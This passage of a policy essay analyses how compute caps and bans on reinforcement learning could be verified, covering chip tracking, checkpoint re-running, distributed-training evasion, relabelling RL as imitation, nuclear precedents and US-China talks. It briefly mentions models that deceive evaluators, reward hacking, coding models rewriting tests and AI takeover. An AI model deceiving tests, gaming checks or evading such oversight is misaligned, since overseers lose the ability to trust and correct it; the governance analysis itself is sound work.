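MIRI estimates that sixteen H100s would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. That estimate is based on each chip doing about 10^15 useful operations a second, which is faster than the speed used for the table. At MIRI's speed, all the times in the table would shrink by a factor of about two and a half.

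On the slower assumption, a developer willing to wait a year could reach 10^24 FLOP with about 80 chips, 10^25 with 800, 10^26 with 8,000 and 10^27 with 80,000. Satellite detection becomes unreliable below about 10,000 chips. It would therefore be a real check on Aguirre's cap of 10^27, because anyone breaking that cap within a year would need a site drawing about 80 MW. It would be of little use for the 10^25 line in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, and of almost no use for MIRI's cap, because the chips needed to break that cap in a year would fit in one shipping container.

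Any cap much below 10^26 FLOP therefore has to depend on chip tracking, with satellites used to catch the largest violations. Checking will get harder if nothing else changes. Newer chips do more work per watt, so a 10 MW site can hold more computing power each year, and the cap would have to fall as training methods improve.

Chip tracking would have to be very accurate to check compliance with MIRI's cap of 10^24. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that governments could make the leading chip makers hand over their production and sales records, compare the totals with the computing power each country declares, and use satellite images and electricity data as a further check. This would reveal a very large secret project. But if auditors accounted for 99% of 20.2 million chips, they would still be missing about 200,000, and a thousand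 chips, or about one in 20,000 of the total, can break the cap in a month. A register of existing chips is unlikely ever to be complete enough to rule that out, so there would always be some doubt about compliance.

Chips that inspectors can't account for might be broken, or spread among hundreds of owners who have no interest in training a model. A secret project would also need skilled researchers, and it would get less from its chips if the treaty stopped work on better methods. Chips also wear out, so if inspectors tracked every new chip, the unaccounted stock would shrink and become less useful over several years. This is a strong argument for tracking new chips before anyone agrees on a cap.

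MIRI's schedule shows how hard small clusters would be to find. The treaty gives each country 120 days to find all its clusters above sixteen H100-equivalents and bring them into declared facilities, but in an appendix Scher and colleagues expect the search for those below 100 to take two years. Most chips are in a few very large data centres, so officials could register most of them quickly even while most clusters were still unregistered. Large data centres could stay where they are. Owners of clusters below 1,000 chips would usually have to move them to a bigger monitored site, but could keep using them remotely.

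### Checking what monitored chips are doing

Inspectors also have to know what the chips at a registered site are computing. A site with 10,000 H100s could pass MIRI's cap in three days, so inspections every few months would be far too infrequent. Scher and colleagues want continuous monitoring by resident inspectors and tamper-proof cameras, along with measurements of power, heat and network traffic. The operator would declare what the chips were doing, and inspectors would check a sample of these declarations by rerunning the work. If inspectors couldn't be confident about what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off, and someone would check that they stayed off.

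Koopmanschap and Barten consider monitored chips a more manageable problem than hidden ones because inspectors know where the monitored chips are and can, as a last resort, cut the power to the building. This would disrupt AI services that people use every day, because they run on the same chips. Most of the other tools exist to avoid having to do this.

The simplest tool is a cloud company's bill, which shows the most training a customer could have done. Software can also recognise AI training from patterns in power use and network traffic. Ansari reports 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but only with customers who weren't trying to fool the software. Nobody has systematically tested how well it works on customers who are. Power readings alone can't distinguish training a model from simulating the climate, and nobody has published how often they would cause a false alarm.

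Inspectors can learn more from network traffic. With 2025 methods, chips training a model exchange far more data than chips running one. A data centre with slow cables between its chips could therefore run models for customers but would struggle to train a large one. Reinforcement learning makes this distinction less clear, because much of the work in that kind of training is running the model.

Re-running declared work would give stronger evidence. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training and records which data it used in between. An inspector picks one interval, repeats the training from the copy saved at its start, and checks that the result matches the next copy. Inspectors would need to repeat only a small part of the run. One per cent of a 10^24 FLOP run is 10^22 FLOP, which would take sixteen H100s about a week at the speed MIRI assumes. Both governments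 would have to trust the computers used for checking, because those computers would hold the developer's model and data.

A matching result in the repeat test proves that the developer did the work it declared, but not that the chips did nothing else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes using sensors to measure a site's power use and estimate how much computing it did in total. The declared jobs would have to account for all of it. Researchers still have to learn how to make that estimate reliable and how to spot programs that a developer has written to pass the repeat test.

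*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes another way to check the same thing. A device records a time-stamped fingerprint of all the data entering and leaving a data centre. The fingerprint is a short code that would change if the data changed. The developer keeps the data and, if an inspector later asks, has to show that the work it declared accounts for the recorded traffic. The developer doesn't have to hand over every file, but the proposal explicitly excludes chips that nobody declared.

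The most precise check would be to have the chips count their own operations. An H100 can already do this, but its counters aren't secure, because Nvidia designed them for finding faults and an owner can access them through the chip's basic software. Ansari estimates that secure versions would take six to eight years or more, including about four years for enough new chips to replace old ones. Scher and colleagues think engineers might develop secure monitoring in two to five years and fit it to existing chips in another one or two, provided somebody is already tracking those chips.

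Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation RAND, interviewed 18 experts and concluded that governments could eventually have six largely independent ways of detecting a violation. Three are technical (security features in chips, devices that intercept network traffic, and sensors), and the other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. They think violators could probably get round the technical methods until research has advanced a good deal. Whistleblower programmes could start with little preparation, but how well they work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are. The study covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, far above MIRI's limit of sixteen chips.

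A commentary in AI Frontiers argues that governments don't have to wait for any of this. It proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies, with permission to read messages, code and records of every computing job. Most AI companies already keep such records. A rival government would learn the companies' secrets this way, but the commentary argues that foreign spies can steal most of those secrets anyway. That may be right, but governments often refuse to hand over things they know a rival could steal.

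I expect human inspectors to be enough to catch a banned training run at a known company, since it is hard to use thousands of chips for weeks without colleagues noticing. The proposal is much less help with an undeclared laboratory.

### Training spread over many sites

Developers usually train a large model in one place because the chips have to exchange so much data. Newer methods let groups of chips share their results less often, so the groups can be in different cities or on different continents. Ansari reports that start-ups had pretrained models of up to 10 billion parameters this way over ordinary internet connections. His figure comes from earlier research, and later projects may well have been larger.

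Training a model of that size takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP on 1 trillion tokens and 9 × 10^23 on 15 trillion, which is just under MIRI's cap. Researchers don't know whether training over the internet can keep up with the largest data centres. Even if it can't, it could threaten a cap as low as MIRI's, which is far below what the leading companies use. It is a smaller threat to a cap of 10^27 FLOP.

Under MIRI's treaty, a developer could not avoid registration just by spreading chips across several buildings. The treaty counts any chips networked to do a job together as a cluster, and it limits an unregistered cluster's total memory as well as its speed, partly to make distributed training harder. But a distributed cluster would be harder to detect. Ten thousand chips in one building draw 10 MW, but if they were divided equally among a hundred buildings, each building would draw 0.1 MW for them and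 a satellite would probably miss them all. Dividing the chips would affect a chip register much less, since it records chips wherever they are.

If a customer rents chips from several cloud companies, each company sees only part of the training run. Governments would need the companies to identify their customers and share records, as banks do to detect money laundering. Ansari warns that if training spread across many sites keeps improving, governments could within a decade lose the ability to detect large runs physically.

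### What nuclear inspections suggest

Supporters of a treaty often point out that governments already check limits on nuclear weapons. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker, who later led the RAND study, examined how they do this and found that test bans and limits on nuclear material work in very different ways.

Unlike a nuclear explosion, a training run produces no distinctive signal that can be detected from far away. An explosion sends out sound and shock waves and releases particles into the air. An international network of about 300 stations picks these up, and analysts work out where they came from. Training a model uses electricity and gives off heat, but so does all other data centre work, and nobody a thousand kilometres away can tell that a run has passed 10^24 FLOP.

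A compute cap resembles the controls on nuclear material. Countries declare how much uranium and plutonium they have and where it is, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measure it, seal it and watch it with cameras. The agency monitors more than 700 facilities. As with chips, most of the material has peaceful uses and few places can produce it. But radioactive material can set off a detector at a border, while a chip looks like any other electronics. A trained model is also easier to pass on than a bomb, so inspectors who find a secret data centre a month late may seize all the chips and still be unable to recover the copies of the model.

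The record of strong nuclear inspection systems is encouraging. Baker found no known major failure by the strongest system of each kind, although they faced only a few serious attempts to cheat. The IAEA's earlier, weaker system concentrated on facilities that countries had declared, and it repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. Governments then gave the agency more power to investigate undeclared sites. The AI proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared have a similar weakness, since they focus mostly on chips that inspectors can already see.

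Baker is fairly optimistic all the same. He thinks that, with enough preparation, checking rules on AI training would be no harder than things governments have already managed, and he roughly estimates that inspections would cost no more than nuclear inspections. He was considering training runs that use thousands of specialised chips in data centres. Because the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones, he recommends starting with a limited system that governments can extend quickly if they become more worried.

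The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but allowed them underground, where they were hard to detect. Governments could similarly start with a compute cap near 10^26 FLOP, where satellites would still detect many violations, and lower it as their chip records improved. That would be too slow for anyone who thinks a model trained with 10^25 FLOP could already be dangerous, and they would need the chip records first.

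## Can a ban on a technique be written and checked?

Even an inspector who has found every chip in a country can't enforce a ban on reinforcement learning (RL) without knowing which methods the ban covers and which of them a company has used. Better wording can make inspection harder, because a better-worded ban often depends on facts that nobody outside the company can see.

### Reinforcement learning under other names

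Suppose a law bans reinforcement learning but allows imitation learning, and a company wants a model that fixes software bugs. At first, 5% of the model's attempts work. As Christiano pointed out in 2023, the company can still use a score to raise that rate.

With expert iteration, it would train the model to imitate the attempts that pass its tests. In the simplest form of RL, this is almost the same calculation. Write π(y) for the probability that the model produces attempt y, and give each attempt a score of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. RL changes the parameters in the direction that raises the average score:

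∇(average score) = p × average of ∇ log π(y) over the attempts that passed

Here p is the share of attempts that pass, and ∇ log π(y) is the direction that makes attempt y more likely. Without the p, the right-hand side is the update for imitating the successful attempts. RL and imitation therefore push the model in the same direction and differ only in step size. They diverge over a long run because RL scores new attempts after each update, but the company could reduce that difference by collecting new attempts every night.

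The company could also train the model on attempts labelled "pass" or "fail", and then ask it for a pass. A model that learned this perfectly would behave just like one that had imitated only the successes.

Or it could have a second model predict which attempts will pass. If each attempt has a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts at a bug works is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%, and a good enough predictor would find a working one.

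Choosing the best of 50 outputs can make any one output at most 50 times as likely, so a trick that the model would try once in a billion outputs stays very rare. If the company trains the model on the chosen outputs and repeats the process, the limit grows 50-fold each round, reaching 50^4, or about 6 million, after four rounds. Lawmakers therefore have a reason to treat repeated training on scored outputs more strictly than a single choice among them.

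They could widen the ban to cover all these methods, but each addition would also catch ordinary work.

| Method | Wording that would cover it | Ordinary work it would also cover |
|---|---|---|
| RL | Changing a model in response to scores for its outputs | Making a chatbot more polite using customers' ratings |
| Imitating the best attempts | Training on outputs that somebody selected by score | Removing wrong answers from artificial maths problems |
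| Asking for a high score | Training on examples labelled with their results | Teaching a model to forecast sales |
| Choosing with a learned predictor | Using one model to rank another's outputs | Blocking offensive replies |

### The lawyer's argument for precise limits

Some campaigners want to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as any AI that could lead to human extinction. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* objects that nobody could apply this rule until the harm had happened. It proposes forbidding specific precursors and making developers strictly liable, meaning that a court could punish them without proof of intent or carelessness. Nuclear agreements already use specific limits, such as 8 kg of plutonium, or a missile that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. For AI, the article suggests limits on abilities such as copying itself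 without help or systematically deceiving people, but only as illustrations.

The lawyer's argument for precision is convincing, but it supports compute caps more than the lawyer intends. The lawyer calls these caps "blunt proxies" that companies would learn to get round. But the nuclear limits look more like a FLOP count than a test for deception, because an inspector can weigh plutonium, while a deceptive model may behave well during the test.

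The post also warns against copying the prohibitions in the EU's AI Act. Those prohibitions bar companies from selling or using social-scoring systems, for example, but not from building them, and the main penalty is a fine. A ban on RL written this way would apply too late, since companies use RL while building a system, before they have anything to sell.

Precise rules do encourage avoidance, as the lawyer admits, citing multinational companies and tax. Many countries' tax laws include a general anti-avoidance rule, which lets officials disregard a scheme whose main purpose is to defeat the law. A technique ban could similarly list the forbidden methods and also cover any other method with substantially the same effect. If companies could ask for a ruling in advance, an honest one could find out whether a method was allowed before it spent money on training.

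### Measuring end-to-end optimisation

Developers could be legally required to "minimise black-box end-to-end optimisation", even though the phrase sets no limit. British employers must protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable", and a developer might similarly have to show that smaller models with readable steps couldn't do the job. Officials would then have to judge what those smaller models could do, which the developer would usually know more about, so a ban needs something easier to measure.

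One option is to limit RL compute, counting every operation used to generate, score or learn from a model's attempts, whatever the company calls the method. That would bring imitation of the best attempts under the same limit as RL. It would do little to restrict small runs. MIRI's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP is enough compute for about 2,000 runs like those in which Jose and Stastny made a Llama model misbehave.

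Lawmakers could also limit the length of an episode, the period over which results can affect an action's score. Suppose the limit is one hour. A shop could train a program to forecast the month's profit from the state of the business at the end of each hour, then use that forecast to score its AI agent. Every episode would be legal, but the agent would still learn to pursue monthly profit. Limiting episodes works only if the law also covers how companies train the programs that score AI agents.

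The third option is to ban rewards that depend on anything that happens after the action being scored. An inspector with the code could trace which data affect the score. The shop's forecaster would again be a problem because it learned from past profits, so the rule would also have to exclude scorers trained on results. It couldn't sensibly exclude human overseers who have learned from experience, since process-based training relies on their foresight. This is the most promising of the three options for a ban aimed at reward hacking, but it depends entirely on access to the code and data.

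In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies compare models by perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token in text it hasn't seen. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that this measures only pretraining. OpenAI's own figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, despite nearly three years of improvements in post-training. A limit on perplexity would therefore restrain large models trained to imitate text but barely restrict RL.

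### What reinforcement learning looks like from outside

If a company discards nine of every ten attempts during RL, about 77% of the operations go into generating text. The chips doing this work behave much like chips serving customers. A power meter can't show whether a request to fix a bug came from a customer or a training program, or whether the reply will be scored.

After each round of learning, the company has to send the updated model's parameters to the chips that generate text, and inspectors could look for these transfers. For a model with 70 billion parameters in 16-bit format, a full copy is 140 gigabytes, while a typical reply is a few kilobytes. But a company that collected more attempts between updates would need fewer transfers, and four rounds of imitating the best attempts would need only four.

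Research on classifying workloads offers limited help. Ansari's 95% accuracy figure is for recognising AI training, so it is weak evidence of how well a classifier could tell RL from ordinary use. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests that software could classify workloads by power draw, memory traffic and who is using the chips. If an agreement banned all new training, the software would only have to separate training from inference. Scher expects most realistic research bans to be harder to enforce this way.

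The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) is more hopeful and lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that inspectors could verify now or soon. They may be able to verify how many chips each team has. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a closer check, in which devices record a data centre's network traffic and a separate system repeats some of the work. In a forum version of the overview, its author expects that checking only totals, such as the split between training and inference, won't be enough.

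This makes a technique ban harder to check than a complete halt to training. *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) compares two kinds of inspection. The first confirms that monitored chips run only approved models, which would support a halt. The second checks that training follows agreed rules, which is arguably more demanding but lets some training continue. Cohen's plan would need the second kind because it allows imitators of any size.

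Even the simpler checks take a lot of computing. Anthropic and several partners built FlashProve, a prototype that proves which model wrote a reply. Producing the proofs took about 72 times as much work per chip as running the model normally, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). At that rate, proving one reply in a thousand would add about 7% to a company's computing. The proof also doesn't cover how the reply is used afterwards, and the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* notes that even during a pause on training, companies might generate data to train on later.

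To enforce a ban on RL, then, inspectors would need the training code, records of what ran, and staff who could explain both.

### Looking for forbidden research

Scher lists 28 measures that could help verify compliance with research restrictions like those in MIRI's treaty. He deliberately leaves open which research a government should forbid, so his list doesn't settle how to define the banned research.

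Research can require very little hardware. Scher cites a study by his colleague Peter Barnett, who found that about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. That is half the number at which the treaty would require registration, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, however, so a secret laboratory would eventually want more chips. It might try to use a large data centre that inspectors already monitor. Scher would have people or software review the training code there for unfamiliar methods. If a company suddenly needed a third less compute because of a new way of choosing its data, the inspectors could ask where the idea came from. Scher considers this review especially valuable, though it wouldn't stop a laboratory from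 using a new method on its own hidden chips.

At known AI companies, he favours software that screens code, experiment logs and research documents, and reports only suspected violations. This would protect trade secrets, but inspectors would have to be sure that the company submitted everything and that nobody could trick the software. Inspectors could also work at the company full-time, as they have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An unexplained jump in a model's abilities would be grounds for investigation, but not proof of forbidden research.

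Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be most effective against secret projects. America's financial regulator gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, which is few enough to make this approach plausible. Scher guesses that a ban would cut the total effort on such research to 1% to 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

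Those estimates assume that people do the research. Scher expects AI systems to do much of it, perhaps all, by the time a treaty takes effect. A secret project would then need chips and a capable model but hardly any experts, so inspectors would have fewer people to interview, and fewer people could report the project. Copies of a small model might even do the research on home computers. But monitoring an AI raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring a person. Inspectors could have software read everything that models write on declared chips, or allow those chips to run only approved models.

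Approving models brings back the problem of measuring what they can do. The AI Futures Project suggests a simpler rule, under which companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Auditors could check that date much more easily than they could check a model's abilities. They would still have to decide which uses count as research, but the group thinks they could learn to do this with some practice.

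Scher is unsure how easy verification would be overall. Interviews and whistleblower schemes could start soon, but most checks on how chips are used need much more development. He also warns that governments could misuse verification powers to spy on opponents or suppress legitimate research.

### Rationing compute by type of work

A company could obey a broad limit on research without anyone having to decide whether a particular run counts as RL. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies report how they divide their compute between different kinds of work, then move some of it away from research that makes AI more capable.

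Each company would log everything its chips do. If an engineer started an RL run, the company would record the run's owner, the chips and hours it used, its code and data, and any other jobs it launched. For a customer's request, the company would log the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the text would feed into training. It would also keep the conversation, unless it had promised the customer not to. If the company kept the log honestly, the log would provide the information about RL that a power meter can't.

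The company would convert its chip-hours into a common unit, then use AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs. Dean and Larsen count work as capabilities research if it makes AI more capable at all, even if the work also makes AI safer. Generating attempts for RL would usually count, and so would training a more capable imitator. A company would gain nothing by labelling its RL as imitation, because both would count against the same allowance.

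Their example shows how a company might divide its compute before and after the change:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Software that checks for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The total that counts towards capabilities falls from 66% to 20%. It is slightly higher than the research row because it also includes customer conversations that the company trains on. In the version on the AI Futures Project's blog, Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI. They think the delay would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use the extra year to set up stronger rules.

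The scheme requires a definition of what makes AI more capable instead of a definition of RL. Dean and Larsen admit that they don't have a precise one. For example, teaching a coding model to stop rewriting tests would make it both safer and more useful to customers. Under their broad definition, this work would count against the capabilities allowance, so some companies might do less of it.

In its August post, the AI Futures Project also thought a regulator would find it very difficult to separate safety research from capabilities research. It suggested making companies publish the code and results of anything they claimed as safety work. A company that passed off capabilities research as safety work would then pay for all of the computing but share the benefit with its competitors. But companies might keep their best methods out of their safety experiments, which would make the experiments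 less useful. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard cap on all the compute a company uses for internal research, which would remove the need for this distinction but would also limit safety work.

Dean and Larsen would have companies publish their figures, perhaps every two weeks, and pay an outside auditor to check them. Each report would describe about 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If a company had put 5% of that compute in the wrong category, the sample would have about a 79% chance (1 − 0.95^30) of including at least one misfiled project. A reader could spot the misfiling only if the project were described accurately enough, so Dean and Larsen want the reports to go through a channel with penalties for false statements, starting with the safety frameworks that California's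 SB 53 requires.

They accept that companies could exploit weaknesses in the basic version to understate their capabilities research, but argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. This is an estimate for a proposed system, not a trial result. If it means six percentage points of all compute, a company with a 15% cap might be using 21%, which would still be a large cut from 66%. An error of that size would be too large for enforcing MIRI's cap, because 6% of a company's 100,000 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in about five days.

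A ration can tolerate errors that would ruin a ban, but both depend on finding all the chips. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any restriction on AI research requires accounting for a company's compute, because the company could otherwise do the forbidden work on compute that its auditors don't know about. An auditor checking a technique ban might approve every RL run in the company's records without knowing about a second data centre.

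### Evaluators inside a few companies

Supporters of technique rules can reply that inspectors working inside a company don't need to recognise RL from a building's electricity use. Few companies train the most capable models, and OpenAI has already begun to give outsiders access. On 16 November 2026 it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, they can see unfinished models, source code and training data, and talk to OpenAI's researchers. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine, among other questions, whether training gave models an incentive to work against their developers.

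An inspector enforcing a rule about rewards would have to find out nearly the same thing. With the code and data, the inspector could see whether a score depended on sales or on an engineer's opinion, and whether the company was repeatedly training a model on that model's best attempts. Many of the definitional problems would also become easier, because a regulator could examine a new method and rule on it before the company used it widely.

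OpenAI's agreements are weaker than a legal inspection. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, though not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the arrangement but says it falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes four levels of assurance, from audits of limited length to continuous checks that can withstand deception. A four-month visit looks much closer to the bottom of that scale.

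Inspectors with permanent access and legal powers could probably enforce a rule about rewards at the leading companies, where a large RL programme involves too many people and records to hide easily. They would have little chance of enforcing it on everyone who can download a model. A single H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could repeat one of Jose and Stastny's harmful training runs in about a day and a half.

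## What each line costs and who would have to agree

A government considering one of these limits will ask what its people would lose and whether other countries would give up the same things. The losses are easiest to count for a compute cap, because researchers keep lists of models and the compute used to train them.

### The models above each limit

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and another 22 that it couldn't rule out. It estimated that only Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4 took more than 10^26. MIRI estimated around the same time that 50 to 100 models were above 10^24.

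| Limit (FLOP) | Models above it | Some it would have blocked | Some it would have allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 50 to 100 | Llama 3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B, Meta's video generator Movie Gen | Llama 3 8B, the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 |
| 10^25 | 33, perhaps up to 55 | GPT-4, Llama 3.1 405B, probably the video generator Sora | DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3 70B |
| 10^26 | 2 | Grok-3, probably Claude Opus 4 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 |

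These counts are too low for late 2026. Grok 4 passed 10^26 FLOP in July 2025, and Epoch AI projects more than 200 models above that line by 2030.

Outsiders also know only roughly how much compute was used to train each model. Epoch rates its estimate as precise for nine of the 33 models. For many of the others, it estimated compute from the model's test scores. When it tried this method on models with known training compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

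Thirty of the 33 are general-purpose language models, and the other three generate video. Epoch looked for biology, audio and game-playing models of that size and found none. A cap of 10^25 FLOP would therefore not have deprived scientists of any specialised model that Epoch knew about, and might have needed few of the exceptions that MIRI wants for medicine. But scientists use general-purpose models too. Meta used 7.2 × 10^23, 6.3 × 10^24 and 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train its Llama 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would have allowed only the smallest of these, and a cap of 10^25 would have allowed the smaller two.

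MIRI's treaty would let people go on using models that already exist, so the real loss is their successors, which nobody can list.

### What a ban on long-horizon reinforcement learning would remove

Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Only part of that progress depends on RL for long tasks. Under a ban like Cohen's, a company could still pretrain on code and train a model to imitate engineers. It could probably also use RL on single functions that a test can check in seconds. The ban would mainly affect agents that work for hours or days and earn a reward only if the finished product works. It would also affect research agents that design an experiment, run it and learn from whether the result was useful.

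Companies could try to build these agents by training them on recordings of people doing long jobs, or by having an overseer score each step. The agents would probably be worse, but it's hard to say how much worse, because developers rarely publish how much of an agent's skill came from training on long tasks.

A hospital that wants a very large imitator would lose more from a compute cap than from the RL ban, while the reverse is probably true for a software company. Under the ban, AI companies would also lose agents that speed up their research, which many supporters of a ban would count as a benefit.

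The losses from following Christiano's advice to minimise black-box optimisation are harder to measure, because the advice still allows it for anything a developer can't reasonably do with smaller models and readable steps. A compute trigger rules out no systems unless the tests that follow find a problem.

### The 2023 argument about coordination

In the 2023 discussion of language-model agents, Christiano said it would be safest not to build powerful AI for a very long time. But this would need strong global coordination, create considerable instability, and place a heavy burden on people who didn't share his worries. He therefore wanted technical work to make the request to governments less demanding. Such work could also let the world tolerate more powerful AI, which could help enforce the rules or show why they were needed. This favours his own line, smaller models with process-based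 RL, because a country could accept it and still have useful agents.

The commenter michaelcohen thought governments would give up more than Christiano expected. He pointed out that rich countries already give up a great deal of growth by restricting immigration and house building, and make similar choices without any treaty. Very few countries have nuclear weapons, even though going without them is a disadvantage. The United States, the European Union and China could press reluctant governments to sign. He also thought a country should ban an AI with a 1% chance of killing everyone, whatever its rivals did.

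His argument supports banning advanced RL while leaving large imitators legal. If imitators were already giving a country, say, 25% growth, he doubted its politicians would risk conflict with a great power to get more.

Christiano replied that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons was an example of strong global coordination, and that AI would probably need somewhat better coordination. Another commenter objected to the comparison with immigration because open borders might double world output once over several decades, whereas advanced AI might multiply an economy by ten to ten thousand in one decade. On those numbers, even a small country that ignored the ban could become the world's largest economy within ten years, so one successful defector would be enough to break the agreement.

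How much that matters depends on what everyone else is allowed to do. Suppose a country with 1% of world output ignores the ban and grows a hundredfold in ten years. If the other economies stood still, it would end up with about half of the world's output. If they used legal imitators to grow by 25% a year, they would expand more than ninefold, and the country that ignored the ban would have about a tenth. If it grew ten-thousandfold, it would dominate either way. The 25% was only an illustration, but the comparison supports leaving useful AI legal, as michaelcohen's line does.

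A compute cap has a different advantage against a small defector, who would need chips to break it. In June 2025 Epoch AI found that the United States owned about 75% of the computing power in its dataset of AI supercomputers, and China 15%. Those two governments could apply a cap to most of the hardware and, with the few countries that make advanced chips, refuse to supply anyone who stayed outside. A ban on RL would give them less control, because a defector could start with a published model and would need far fewer chips. The compute cap would lose some of its advantage as training methods improve.

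### Amodei's proposal and competition law

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called on the industry to slow down until safety research catches up. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, the proposal has three steps. Independent evaluators would work inside AI companies, then companies in democratic countries would coordinate, and finally governments would seek a worldwide agreement with inspections. Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported the call the same day.

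Amodei suggested that companies could coordinate on both the amount of training compute they use and their techniques, including how they structure training runs and how far they let AI improve AI. They could also agree on checkpoints. For example, a model that could break into software at a certain rate would have to pass alignment tests before its developer trained it further.

American companies could break competition law by making such an agreement themselves. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some of these, including price fixing and simple limits on output, as illegal "per se", so companies can't defend them by pointing to their benefits. Courts judge other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a promise to slow AI development could count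 as a limit on output, and that a good safety reason would probably not save it. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from engineers, who had argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

The firm thinks an agreement to fund safety research together would look much better to a court if each company set its own timetable, but then the companies might not slow down. A shared cap on training compute looks closest to a limit on output. An agreement to keep automated graders from reading a model's reasoning looks more like an ordinary safety standard and might be easier to defend, though it would slow development much less.

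Existing antitrust exemptions, such as the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, give only partial protection. Amodei accepts that some useful coordination would need government mediation or a waiver. The antitrust problem mostly disappears if Congress sets the limit, since each company would be obeying the law. Embedded evaluators don't require an agreement between competitors either, and Anthropic committed to them on its own.

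### The American and Chinese governments

*The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown within days of Amodei's essay, saying that America had to stay ahead of China. Amodei conceded that a limit both countries could verify might not be achievable. MIRI accepts that its treaty would require America to give up its lead, which Trump has refused to do.

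The two governments have still begun to talk. In late September they agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official announcements. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council called them the "AI Dialogue". Both governments said the next exchange would take place in November at the latest. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the work had begun and that he expected the two sides to share ways of testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)).

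Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should take part in any military decision an AI makes, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and said he would accept reasonable regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Trump's administration moved in the same week to stop Chinese companies from using advanced AI chips remotely. The leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

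None of these agreements limits what anyone may train. The incident channel would suit a trigger better than a ban. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to tell each other about. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

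### When a limit could be relaxed

Countries might accept a strict limit more readily if they knew under what conditions it would end. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) imagines a compute cap signed by China and the members of NATO, and asks what would have to be true before the signatories raised it. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties Finke surveys contains a test for when its limits should end altogether. Most have only rules for countries that want to leave.

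Finke grades possible conditions partly on accuracy, meaning a condition should be met only when the risks have really fallen, even if companies try hard to satisfy it. It should also be easy to verify and leave governments some control over their own affairs.

| Condition for raising the cap | Accuracy | Ease of verification | National control |
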